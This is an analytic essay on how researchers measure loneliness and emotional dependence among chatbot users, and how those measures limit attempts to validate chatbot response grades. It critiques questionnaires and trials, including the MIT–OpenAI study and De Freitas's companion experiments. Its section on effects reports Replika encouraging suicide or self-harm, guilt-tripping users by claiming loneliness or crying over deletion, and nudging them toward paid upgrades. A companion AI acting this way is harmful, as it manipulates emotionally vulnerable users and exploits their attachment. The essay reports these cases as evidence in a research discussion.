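Researchers can validate a response grade only against an outcome that they can measure well. Almost everyone who studies loneliness or attachment among chatbot users measures them by questionnaire, so flaws in the questionnaires limit what any trial can show about the grades. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that used four of these questionnaires. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Most of the problems with these questionnaires appear in that trial.

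### Loneliness, contact and wellbeing

Psychologists usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 items on how often a person feels, for example, left out or in tune with others. Each answer is scored from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. When Daniel Russell tested the third version in 1996, people's scores correlated at 0.73 with their scores a year later. That is good evidence that the scale is reliable, but it also suggests that loneliness changes slowly.

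Fang and colleagues used the ULS-8, an eight-item short form that Hays and DiMatteo published in 1987. Participants rate how often they lack companionship, have no one to turn to, feel isolated, or have people around them but not with them. Researchers reverse the scores on the two positive items (being outgoing, and being able to find companionship when they want it) before averaging all eight. The item about being outgoing is arguably closer to personality than to loneliness. No item specifies a period such as the past week, so the answers describe someone's life in general and may not change after a few good weeks.

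The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale measures people's actual social contact. Respondents count the relatives they have recently seen or heard from, those they could talk to about private matters, and those they could call on for help, and then do the same for friends. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), and researchers usually treat a total below 12 out of 30 as a sign that someone is at risk of isolation. Lubben and colleagues tested the scale in 2006 on older people living at home in three European communities. The MIT and OpenAI participants had a mean age of 40 and an average score of about 19.

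This scale is a crude measure of whether chatbot use displaces contact with people. Only two of the six items concern recent contact. They count people, not hours, so someone who goes from having dinner with a friend four times a week to once a week would get the same score. A phone call counts as much as a visit. The answers also come in bands, so a drop from eight friends to five doesn't change the score, while a drop from five to two lowers one item from 4 to 2 and the average of the six items by 0.33.

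The WHO-5, a wellbeing index from the World Health Organization, is broader. People rate how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had a daily life full of things that interested them. Each of the five answers scores from 0 to 5, and researchers multiply the total by four for a score out of 100. Doctors often treat a score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression. None of the questions is about being with other people, so the WHO-5 can show whether a user's general wellbeing has improved, but not whether the chatbot has changed their relationships. Because its questions cover a set two-week period, it suits a month-long trial better than the ULS-8 does.

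### Scales for dependence

For emotional dependence, Fang and colleagues adapted the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale, which was built to study dependence on other people. To validate the original scale, Sirvent-Ruiz and four co-authors (2022) tested 762 people, of whom they classed 212 as emotionally dependent. Another 272 had an addiction but were not emotionally dependent, and 278 came from the general population. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, and found the same two groups of questions in all three samples. One covers submission, meaning accommodating and giving way to the other person, and the other covers craving, an urgent need for them accompanied by distress. Including a clinical group is a strength that few of the newer scales for AI share.

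The MIT and OpenAI trial used only the five craving items, reworded to refer to a chatbot instead of another person. Participants rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) whether they felt an unbearable emptiness when the chatbot distanced itself, could not bear to lose access to it, needed it more than other people need their chatbots, always needed it to be available, and thought they were emotionally dependent on it.

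The trial's other measure of attachment was the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. The items include constantly thinking about the chatbot, opening it without meaning to, failing to cut back, losing sleep, losing interest in other activities, and deceiving family or a therapist about how much one uses it. Vasiliu (2026) reports in the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* that the scale's developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that scores rose with time spent and with depression. Vasiliu calls the scale's test-retest reliability high but gives no figure.

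The scale has performed less well in Turkish. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, tested a translation on 301 adults. Answers to the 11 items were closely related, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 out of 1, but alpha can be high even when a scale mixes several things. They therefore also tested whether a single underlying trait could account for the pattern of answers, and found that it fitted badly. The comparative fit index was 0.819 (researchers usually want at least 0.90), and the error measure, RMSEA, was 0.178 (they usually want less than 0.08). The fit was poor even though they used the same 301 people to find the structure and to confirm it, which should have made a good fit easier to get. Tiring and İslamoğlu nonetheless conclude that the Turkish scale is valid and reliable.

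Papers describe the scale's scoring inconsistently. Tiring and İslamoğlu describe the original answers as running from 1 to 4, but their own version has five options. Vasiliu reports four options but a maximum total of 55, which would require five. Fang and colleagues give the range as 1 to 4 in one place and 1 to 5 in others. Anyone who compares averages across studies has to check which version each one used.

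Researchers have produced many more scales since 2025:

- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, wrote 20 items for Chinese college students, in four groups: loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, using the chatbot to change one's mood, and negative effects on life. A second sample confirmed the structure.
- Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, developed another scale for a similar population.
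- *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* evaluates an eight-item scale that yields one overall score. It has no clinical cut-off, so researchers can say that one student scores higher than another, but not that either of them is dependent.
- The LLM-D12, which researchers have translated into Arabic and, in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), into Spanish, separates dependence on chatbots for thinking and decisions from treating them as companions.
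- *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) is about attachment itself. Its items include regarding the AI as an emotional companion, feeling guilty about neglecting it, and wanting to comfort it when it seems to feel bad.

The LLM-D12's distinction matters when grading how chatbots treat lonely users. Someone who can't write an email without ChatGPT and someone who can't get to sleep without talking to it might get the same total on a scale that mixes the two kinds of dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that several scales do mix them. One scale combined items on finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT with items on ChatGPT being like an intimate friend. In another, the questions labelled "functional dependence" mostly measured trust in the AI's answers. Researchers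 also reused scales for purposes the scales hadn't been validated for, so two studies of "AI dependence" may have measured different things.

Dagnino and colleagues found that almost all the studies relied on surveys, and only one used an observer's ratings. More than half sampled college or university students. Most took a single measurement, which can show that a scale separates heavy users from light ones, but not whether a person's score changes when their dependence does. A trial needs a scale that detects such changes. Vasiliu likewise describes the evidence as lacking clinical correlates, meaning that researchers have not tied the scores to what a clinician would find. In one study that followed users for a year, the finding also depended on which scale the researchers used.

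### When the other party is a chatbot

Replacing "my partner" with "the chatbot" changes what a question means, sometimes a good deal. For example, feeling empty when a partner becomes distant is a response to something the partner did. It's harder to know what participants picture when the chatbot becomes distant. They might think of an outage, a new version with a cooler tone, or a refusal to play a romantic role. Many will never have noticed anything like this, and they will presumably tick "disagree" whether or not they are attached to the chatbot.

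The item about always needing the chatbot to be available has the opposite problem. Agreeing with it about another person suggests anxious attachment, but a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day might agree with it as they would about their internet connection. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants' accounts of their own behaviour did not match some current measures of AI dependence, particularly those based on time spent.

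A trial of a companion app that leaves out the submission items and measures only craving could miss a large part of users' attachment. Although a chatbot rarely asks its user to give way, Fang and colleagues themselves note that dependence on the companion app Replika often involves feeling that the chatbot has needs the user must meet. This feeling is closer to submission than to craving, and the affective bonding scale's items on guilt and comfort cover it directly.

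Some researchers have reworded items more carefully. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, researchers replaced references to partners, rewrote the items that still sounded romantic, and had five experts rate the result. The average relevance rating was 0.96 out of 1. This is a useful check on the wording, but the experts were judging whether the items look right, which is similar to clinicians agreeing that a chatbot's reply looks good.

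The loneliness scale can also change in meaning without being reworded. A user who talks to a chatbot every night may now say that they can find companionship when they want it and that they have someone to turn to. Their loneliness score would then fall even if they saw no more people than before. If loneliness is a felt lack of connection, they are less lonely and better off in that respect. But the chatbot wouldn't have helped them reconnect with other people, and you can't tell from the score alone whether a fall came from talking to a chatbot or from more contact with people.

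### Little room to improve

The MIT and OpenAI participants came from an online panel of American adults, and 71.5% of them had never used a companion chatbot. Unsurprisingly, few were dependent on one. The table shows their average starting score on each measure and how far that average could have improved before reaching the end of the scale.

| Measure | Range | Average at start (SD) | Most the average could improve | Coefficient from start to end |
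|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 (0.77) | 1.22 (1.6 SD) | 0.88 |
| Contact with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 (0.92) | 1.77 (1.9 SD) | 0.87 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 1.45 (0.73) | 0.45 (0.6 SD) | 0.76 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 4 or 1 to 5 | 1.20 (0.35) | 0.20 (0.6 SD) | 0.72 |

An average of 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1 means that most people disagreed with nearly every item. At most 23% of them could have averaged 3, the midpoint, or higher, and the true share was probably much smaller. Because of this floor effect, measured dependence could rise a lot but hardly fall, so the trial was much better able to detect a chatbot that increased dependence than one that reduced it.

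The low level of dependence in this panel makes it hard to validate a response grade. OpenAI's emotional reliance standard covers how to respond to people who are already attached. If a company tested a better-graded policy on a panel like this one, dependence might barely change, and the company could wrongly conclude that the grade was worthless. Recruiting people who score high at the start would solve this, but people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, partly because some of the extremity was chance. They would seem to improve under any policy, so they have to be compared with a randomized group rather than with their own earlier scores.

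Fang and colleagues measured baseline dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, after participants had begun using their assigned chatbot. This timing is reasonable because people can't easily rate their need for a chatbot they haven't tried, but the baseline would include any attachment that formed in the first few days.

Loneliness scores have more room to change, but they mostly stay close to where they started. The coefficient of 0.88 means that a person who started one point lonelier than another ended, on average, 0.88 points lonelier, with the other factors in the model held equal. If the spread of scores was about the same at both times, starting scores account for roughly 77% (0.88 squared) of the variation in final scores. The remaining 23% includes the effects of the chatbot, everything else that happened that month, and measurement error.

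Because loneliness is so stable, adjusting for people's starting loneliness removes most of the variation between them, which makes a small effect easier to detect. With this adjustment, a trial could detect the hypothetical harm of 0.03 SD from the earlier example with about 3,900 people in each group instead of 17,400. Each group would still be four times the size of the whole MIT and OpenAI sample, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial that large.

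### How much change matters

A study can detect an effect too small for anyone to notice. Medical researchers use the term "minimal important difference" for the smallest change in a score that patients would consider worthwhile. The best way to find it is to ask people whether they feel no different, a little better or much better, then see how far scores moved among those who said "a little better". For the WHO-5, researchers commonly use 10 points out of 100, which amounts to raising two or three of the five answers by one step.

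The ULS-8 has no agreed threshold for an important change, and the AI dependence scales are too new to have one. A common rule of thumb, when nothing better exists, is half a standard deviation. On the loneliness scale in the MIT and OpenAI trial, that would be about 0.39 points, or three of the eight answers shifting by one step. The differences in final loneliness between the voice and text chatbots were 0.03 to 0.04 points, about a tenth of that. On the dependence scale, half a standard deviation is about 0.37 points. The average participant was 0.45 points above the scale's minimum, so their score would have had to fall about four fifths of the way to the minimum to count as an important improvement.

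An average can also hide changes that matter greatly to a few people. Suppose a new policy left 98% of users unchanged and moved the other 2% up two points on the dependence scale, from mild agreement that they need the chatbot to something like desperation. The average would rise by only 0.04 points, which looks trivial. Trials should therefore also report how many people got much worse or much better. That requires a threshold for "much worse", which is hard to choose without clinical cut-offs.

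### Questionnaires and behaviour

People don't always know or report what they do. *Prevalence and correlates of problematic smartphone use in a large random sample* cites a Taiwanese questionnaire on problematic mobile phone use. Agreement between young people's answers and their parents' ranged from 0.26 to 0.44 after allowing for chance, while the same people's answers two weeks apart agreed at 0.41 to 0.78. Parents don't see everything, but agreement this low means that at least one side was often wrong. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has a further difficulty, since someone who deceives their therapist about their chatbot use may well answer its questions dishonestly too.

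A response policy could also change people's answers to a questionnaire without changing their behavior. After a month of reminders that a chatbot should not replace people, like the one in OpenAI's sample reply, a user may be less willing to agree that they are emotionally dependent because they have learned that this is the wrong answer. Their dependence score would then fall, which would seem to confirm the grade, even if they still talked to the chatbot as much as before.

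Researchers can also use chat records, since survey answers may reflect how users see themselves more than what they do, as Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) warn in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They compared 4,076 survey responses with the results of automated classifiers, AI models that label conversations for signs such as seeking support or showing affection, and found that the two correlated. But classifiers have a serious drawback for validating a response grade, because they are applied to the same conversations as the grader. Users will probably express less affection to a more restrained chatbot, and the classifier results would look like progress whether or not those users had anyone else to be affectionate with.

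How much someone uses a chatbot is easy to record but a poor guide to attachment. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use can be casually enjoying the chatbot, getting a little extra reassurance, or relying on it to manage their emotions. It might be more informative to record whether people start using the chatbot at times when they used to sleep or see friends, and how they behave when the service is down.

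Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, combined both approaches in a trial with people in the UK. Each week participants rated, from 0 to 100, how sad they felt when conversations ended, how understood they felt, and how much they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. The averages on these three measures were between 42 and 50, so scores could rise or fall. Sadness at the end of a chat is much milder than unbearable emptiness, which is probably why ordinary users report it, but it is also weaker evidence of harm. The researchers also recorded signs of attachment in what participants did.

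Better-graded replies are supposed to improve users' lives outside the chat, which are harder to observe. Researchers could ask people each evening which meals they ate alone, whom they met, and how long they spent together. These are still self-reports, but answering "Did you eat dinner with anyone tonight?" takes much less interpretation than answering "Do you feel isolated from others?" Time-use surveys already collect this kind of information by taking people through the previous day. With participants' consent, researchers could also check the answers against phone records and location data, which don't depend on memory.

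Such counts would probably change sooner than scores on the loneliness scale. A user who takes a chatbot's advice and calls a friend has changed their behaviour that day, while their general sense of having companionship may take months to shift. Asking every day also reduces the effect of any one unusual evening. But a count can't replace the loneliness scale, because people can be happy eating alone or lonely when eating with others. Someone who meets more people because they started a job they dislike would look like a success on the count alone. If a better-graded policy raised the number of people users met but left loneliness unchanged after a month, it would be reasonable to conclude that the policy had reduced isolation and that the trial was too short to show whether loneliness would also fall.

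## Whether emotional reliance is a harm or only a sign of need

A fall in a user's dependence score is an improvement only if depending on the chatbot was bad for them. OpenAI's standard treats attachment as a concern because it can damage the user's relationships or wellbeing, or lead them to neglect obligations. A grader reading a conversation can see how attached a user says they are but usually can't tell whether they have, for example, stopped calling their sister. The grade therefore depends mostly on how users express attachment.

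People tend to hold one of three views about relying on a chatbot for emotional support: it is bad in itself, it is bad only when it has bad effects, or it is mainly a sign of loneliness and sometimes helps.

### Bad in itself

In *Missing the human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) argue that a companion chatbot damages its user's dignity. They say people care for one another because they know what it is to be in need, and a person's worth depends on relationships in which care can go both ways. A companion app invites users to confide in it as they would in a friend, but it can't feel hurt, need anything or decide to stay, so users put real trust and affection into a conversation with no one. They add that the commercial motive makes this worse. The three researchers each used the companion app Replika for about two weeks, and when one asked for a friendly selfie, the app sent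 a blurred romantic one and a prompt to upgrade.

On this argument, users can be harmed without feeling worse. Suppose you learned that someone had paid a close friend of ten years to spend time with you. You would probably feel that those years were worth less than you had thought, even though you were happy at the time. If a Replika user is in a similar position, a loneliness scale won't detect the loss.

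One difference is that Replika users often know what they are talking to. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, describe one who wrote both that "she's not real" and that they "really" loved each other. Monti and colleagues could reply that knowing this doesn't make the relationship mutual. But few would say that a widow who talks to her dead husband's photograph every night is damaging her dignity. Replika may be different because its maker advertises it as a companion "who cares".

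If the problem is the false promise, OpenAI's sample reply avoids some of it by telling the user that ChatGPT is not there to replace people, although it also says that ChatGPT is "really glad" the user enjoys their talks. If the problem is instead the lack of reciprocity, every warm reply adds to it, and grading replies higher for empathy encourages the harm.

### Dependence between people

People also depend on each other, and psychologists don't generally regard that as a fault. Robert Bornstein distinguishes destructive overdependence from healthy dependency, which means seeking help when the situation calls for it, and from dysfunctional detachment, the habit of keeping too much distance from others. *Intrapersonal dynamics of closeness versus distance* (Bornstein and Thomson, 2024) measured all three in 229 adults. The craving questions in the MIT and OpenAI trial don't measure healthy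 dependency, so someone who never turned to anybody, human or machine, could get the best possible score.

In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), the psychologist Brooke Feeney tested whether accepting a person's dependence makes them more independent. She asked partners about each other and observed them in the laboratory, where she also varied the help one partner gave the other during a task. She then followed couples for six months to see how they pursued goals on their own. People whose partners responded sensitively to their distress were less dependent and more self-sufficient. One plausible reason is that people are more willing to try things without help when they trust that help will be there.

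If this held for chatbots, a reply that gently pushed an anxious user away might make them cling, while a reply that accepted them might make it easier for them to go elsewhere. But Feeney's participants relied on someone who shared their life and could notice if they relied too much. Acceptance from a chatbot that is never busy may not have the same effect. *Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) considers partners who support both dependence and independence, and a grading standard could reward replies that support both.

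In *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, therapy patients' sense of depending on treatment correlated at 0.60 with seeing no alternative to it, but at only 0.24 with their emotional bond. If chatbot users are similar, someone who is fond of ChatGPT and has friends may be fine, while someone with nobody else is more worrying.

### Bad because of its effects

A more common worry is that the chatbot takes the place of people. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions that they are upset and gets a kind answer. The next time they are upset, they think of the chatbot first, because it is always available and they don't risk embarrassing themselves.

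Those who see emotional reliance as a harm mainly cite the MIT and OpenAI trial. Among participants assigned to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT for four weeks, the preference for taking a personal issue to a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for taking it to an AI rose by 11.6%. These preferences barely changed among participants assigned other topics, but shifted by 5.4% and 9.5% in the same directions among those who could choose their topics. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot change what people say they prefer. It is weaker evidence that people lose contact with others, since someone may like to rehearse a problem with ChatGPT and still see their friends as often as before.

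Reliance can also make a product's other faults more dangerous. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health that Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts had both. Replika sometimes encouraged suicide or self-harm. It told users that it was lonely without them, and one user felt guilty because it "began to cry" when they said they planned to delete it. When the company moved free features behind a subscription, some people who couldn't afford it wrote of suicidal feelings.

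These users often stayed because the app also comforted them, whereas a casual user could have deleted it. Kirk and colleagues found in their trial that people can go on wanting a chatbot without liking it more. Users are also vulnerable to the decisions of the company, which removed Replika's intimate features in February 2023. Monti and colleagues recount that some users grieved. A month later, the company let people who had signed up before the change switch back. Laestadius and colleagues found the posts they studied by searching for words such as "depressed" and "lonely", so their counts can't show how common these harms are.

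Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, another companion service. Intense use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, most strongly when they came for companionship. The researchers suspect a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to the chatbot, see others even less and become lonelier. That is possible, but if most of the harm came from chatbots replacing time with other people, one would expect the worst results among people who had friends to lose. The survey also shows only correlations, which could arise because isolated, unhappy people use companions more.

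### A sign of need, and sometimes a help

Users usually say their loneliness began before they used the app. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users said they turned to it to combat loneliness, including one who was alone in a hospital. Most of the lonely users in Laestadius and colleagues' sample said they were already lonely.

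*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the view that distress comes before reliance. It studied adolescents with a cross-lagged panel model, which measures two things repeatedly and tests whether each predicts later changes in the other. Among these Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* reports that the desires to escape and to socialise explained part of the link from distress to dependence. This is evidence against a large harm from AI dependence in general, though it may not apply to people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

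The best-known evidence that companion chatbots help is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard loneliness scale, 90% were lonely and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Thirty students (3%) wrote, without being prompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the others, 23% said it had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced those relationships, and 69% reported neither.

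If even a few of those thirty were right, a policy that made Replika colder could lead to deaths. A grader reading their chats would probably have found a lot of emotional reliance, and some of it may have kept them alive. But nobody knows what they would have done without the app. Replika also referred users to crisis lines when they used certain words, which may account for some of the benefit. The survey missed anyone who had died and students who had quit within a month, presumably including many whom the app had upset. Maples and colleagues say the positive findings need further study because of selection bias.

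### Addicted to friends

A high dependence score may also partly reflect how researchers write and score questionnaires. Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, took well-known scales for social media addiction and replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends". They gave the 37 items to 807 people, recruited mainly through UK universities. Researchers in this field often count someone as addicted if they answer "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on more than half the items. By that rule, 69% of participants were addicted to their friends. When the rule required such answers on every item, only five people qualified.

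The paper is a satire, but its scale did well on the field's usual checks. Scores were stable over four weeks, and people with higher scores took more risks with their health. These checks therefore can't distinguish an illness from ordinary affection. This doesn't show that attachment to a chatbot is harmless, because the ample evidence that friends are good for people comes from other research. On the friend scale, items about thinking of friends and wanting to see them averaged 3.34 out of 5, while those about lost sleep, neglected work and ignored family averaged 2.37. A chatbot scale that reported these two kinds of item separately would show whether a user was experiencing the harms that OpenAI's definition mentions.

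Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, apply the same criticism to ChatGPT. They count at least four ChatGPT addiction scales, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and find no convincing evidence of the impaired control and damage to daily life that an addiction requires. *Can ChatGPT be addictive?* (2025) argues instead that heavy users may develop tolerance and let ChatGPT conflict with their priorities. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research that attributes compulsive use partly to chatbot design. If design can produce compulsive use, reliance is sometimes more than a sign of need.

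Calling a habit an addiction can also change how people describe themselves. The *To Vima* article "Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media" reports an experiment with 824 adults in which most of those encouraged to see their Instagram use as addictive readily did so, even without real symptoms. A chatbot that repeatedly hints that a user is too attached could therefore raise the user's dependence score without making them more dependent.

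### Treating the symptom or the cause

If reliance is only a sign of loneliness, a reply that discourages it treats only the symptom. The user stops telling the chatbot how much it means to them, and the grade improves, but they are as lonely as before. They may even be worse off. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Laestadius and a colleague warn that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human could deepen isolated users' distress. This is a reasonable worry, but it comes from an opinion paper and is not yet a finding. If reliance cuts people off from others, reducing it should make them less lonely, though perhaps only after some months.

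A simple survey can't settle whether reliance is a harm or only a sign of need, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose loneliness and reliance correlate at 0.5, and the overall spread of loneliness stays the same over time. Suppose also that, apart from any effect of reliance, someone who starts 1 SD lonelier than average is still 0.9 SD lonelier some months later.

- If reliance has no effect on loneliness, it will still correlate with later loneliness at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
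- If each SD of reliance adds 0.1 SD of loneliness, the correlation will be 0.55.
- If each SD of reliance removes 0.1 SD of loneliness, the correlation will be 0.35.

Reliant users will look lonelier whether reliance is only a sign of loneliness, a cause of it or a relief from it. A reply that reduces reliance does nothing for loneliness if reliance is only a sign, helps if it is a cause and does harm if it is a relief. Adjusting for users' loneliness at the start of the study would help, but it would not account for a breakup or lost job during the study that made someone both lonelier and more reliant.

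The table sets out observations that would separate these possibilities.

| Observation | Reliance causes loneliness | Reliance is only a sign | Reliance relieves loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users randomly assigned to replies that reduce reliance | Become less lonely and see more people | Stay as lonely as the others | Become lonelier |
| One person followed week by week | Sees fewer people after reliance rises | Sees fewer people before reliance rises | Feels less lonely after reliance rises |
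| A companion app shuts down for several months | Users are less lonely once the upset passes | Loneliness returns to its usual level | Users stay lonelier |

Only the first of these, a randomized trial, gives a clean comparison. It has to follow people who leave for another app, and measure loneliness and contact outside the chat. The first weeks after a shutdown would be hard to interpret because people grieve the loss of bad things as well as good ones. Researchers could also arrange a weekly visitor for some lonely users and see whether they used the chatbot less. If they did, loneliness was causing at least part of their reliance, but the reliance could still have been adding to the loneliness.

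The answer may differ between users, so a trial should record at the start whether each person has anyone else to turn to. None of these observations would refute Monti and colleagues' objection, which would apply even if every user became less lonely. Someone who shares their view would have to judge the replies directly, for example by checking whether the chatbot claims feelings it doesn't have.

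## Experiments lasting one conversation to one week

Much of the belief that good replies relieve loneliness comes from short experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people chat for 15 minutes at a time and rate how lonely they felt. In one experiment, they gave different people different kinds of reply. Few other researchers have varied reply quality and then measured loneliness.

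Participants rated statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale. The wording comes from the UCLA scale, but participants rated how they felt at that moment. Most lonely people have evenings when they don't feel lonely, so such a score can fall by several points in 15 minutes without any change in the person's usual level of loneliness.

### Chatbot, stranger, video or nothing

In the first experiment, 601 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks spent 15 minutes on one of several activities. Some talked to Jessie, a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3, and some typed messages to another participant. Others watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who messaged another participant. It fell from 31.9 to 28.8 among the 37 who watched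 YouTube, and rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among the 58 who sat alone.

These groups are too small to support De Freitas and colleagues' conclusions that the chatbot worked as well as a person and better than YouTube. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between person and chatbot could be anywhere from about 7 points in the person's favour to 6 in the chatbot's, a range nearly twice the size of either group's fall in loneliness. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a range from about −1 to 8. The experiment does show that chatting works better than sitting alone for 15 minutes with instructions to do nothing.

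The researchers also dropped 305 of the 601 participants for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results were similar with those people included. Another group talked to Jessie and was meant to believe it was human. Most of them didn't, and the researchers analyzed only the 32 who did, so membership in that group was no longer random.

### Useless, helpful and caring replies

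A later experiment is more useful for judging response grades. It randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. The first, Jessie, was caring and friendly. The second helped with any topic but replied formally and without emotion. The third declined everything except arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar.

| Chatbot | People | Feeling heard (0 to 100) | Perceived performance (0 to 100) | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
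|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 492 | 70.6 | 82.3 | 36.3 | 27.5 |
| Helpful assistant | 441 | 24.9 | 68.9 | 35.8 | 33.7 |
| Arithmetic, units and grammar only | 448 | 11.5 | 51.2 | 36.6 | 37.1 |

The caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 9.2 points more than the most limited one and 6.6 points more than the helpful one. De Freitas and colleagues report the 9.2-point gap as 0.50 SD, but they divide by the standard deviation of the changes in loneliness. Dividing by the standard deviation of loneliness itself, which their figures imply is about 29 points, gives roughly 0.3 SD. That is a moderate effect for 15 minutes of typing, though it is below the half-SD rule of thumb for an important change.

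To find out why the caring chatbot did better, the researchers asked people how much they felt heard, using items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how competent they found the chatbot. Feeling heard statistically accounted for 6.1 points of the 6.6-point difference between the caring and helpful chatbots, and perceived competence accounted for much less.

This looks close to passing Prentice's fourth condition, with feeling heard as the surrogate. But people rated how heard and how lonely they felt in the same sitting, and someone who enjoyed the chat would probably answer both questions positively. Research on other conversations suggests that such ratings reflect one overall impression. In *SENSE-7* (2025), users scored AI agents on seven aspects of empathy, and the scores were so consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha 0.96) that the researchers averaged them. That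 average correlated at about 0.6 with wanting to use the agent again and with thinking the task had gone well.

If the three chatbots are treated as three response policies, higher ratings went with more relief, and the three points lie fairly close to a straight line. But the policies were extremely far apart, since one of them refused to hold a conversation at all. Two successive versions of ChatGPT differ far less. The researchers also changed more than the replies. The caring chatbot had a human name, while the other two were called "AI assistant" and labelled each message as machine-generated.

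The rating also came from the user. Nobody scored Jessie's replies against a written standard such as OpenAI's, under which a chatbot should be kind to a lonely person and also support their other relationships. So the experiment is good evidence that warm conversation brings more relief than curt help, but only indirect evidence of how a higher compliance rate would affect users.

### Seven days

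De Freitas and colleagues also had 314 people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only rated their loneliness once a day. These counts include only people who completed all seven days. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), but including the dropouts gave similar results. Across the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 SD.

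The group without a chatbot also grew less lonely over the week. The researchers suggest that daily questions about their feelings may have seemed caring. People who had just finished a chat scored lower on loneliness than this group on most days, but the gap did not widen.

That comparison favours the chatbot, because it measures one group minutes after a pleasant conversation. A better test of lasting change is how people felt just before each session, most of a day after the previous one. The chatbot group's average then was 36.6, no better than the other group's scores of 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5. As far as these averages show, the relief had gone by the next day. Nobody measured loneliness in the hours between, so the relief could have worn off at any point.

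The working paper's abstract said that the chatbot "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which is a fairer description. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) says that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions". In an article for the general public, carried by To Vima, De Freitas wrote that the best of these apps "really do work".

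Someone who lives alone might reasonably want a pleasant fifteen minutes each evening, even if the benefit doesn't last. But a company that treats a better grade as a sign that users are better off is usually claiming more than short-term relief. In a two-week student trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students' mood was better after chats, but they did not become less lonely.

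Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar by De Freitas, reports that the loneliest people gained most. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average over time, so this may be all the result shows unless these people were compared with equally lonely people who had no chatbot.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants often work out what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers hope for, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is a serious risk when a caring chatbot called Jessie appears between two sets of questions about loneliness. On the first day of the week-long experiment, participants also had to pick the topic of the questions from "loneliness", "joint pain" and "nutritional advice", so even those who hadn't noticed the topic before knew it for the other six days.

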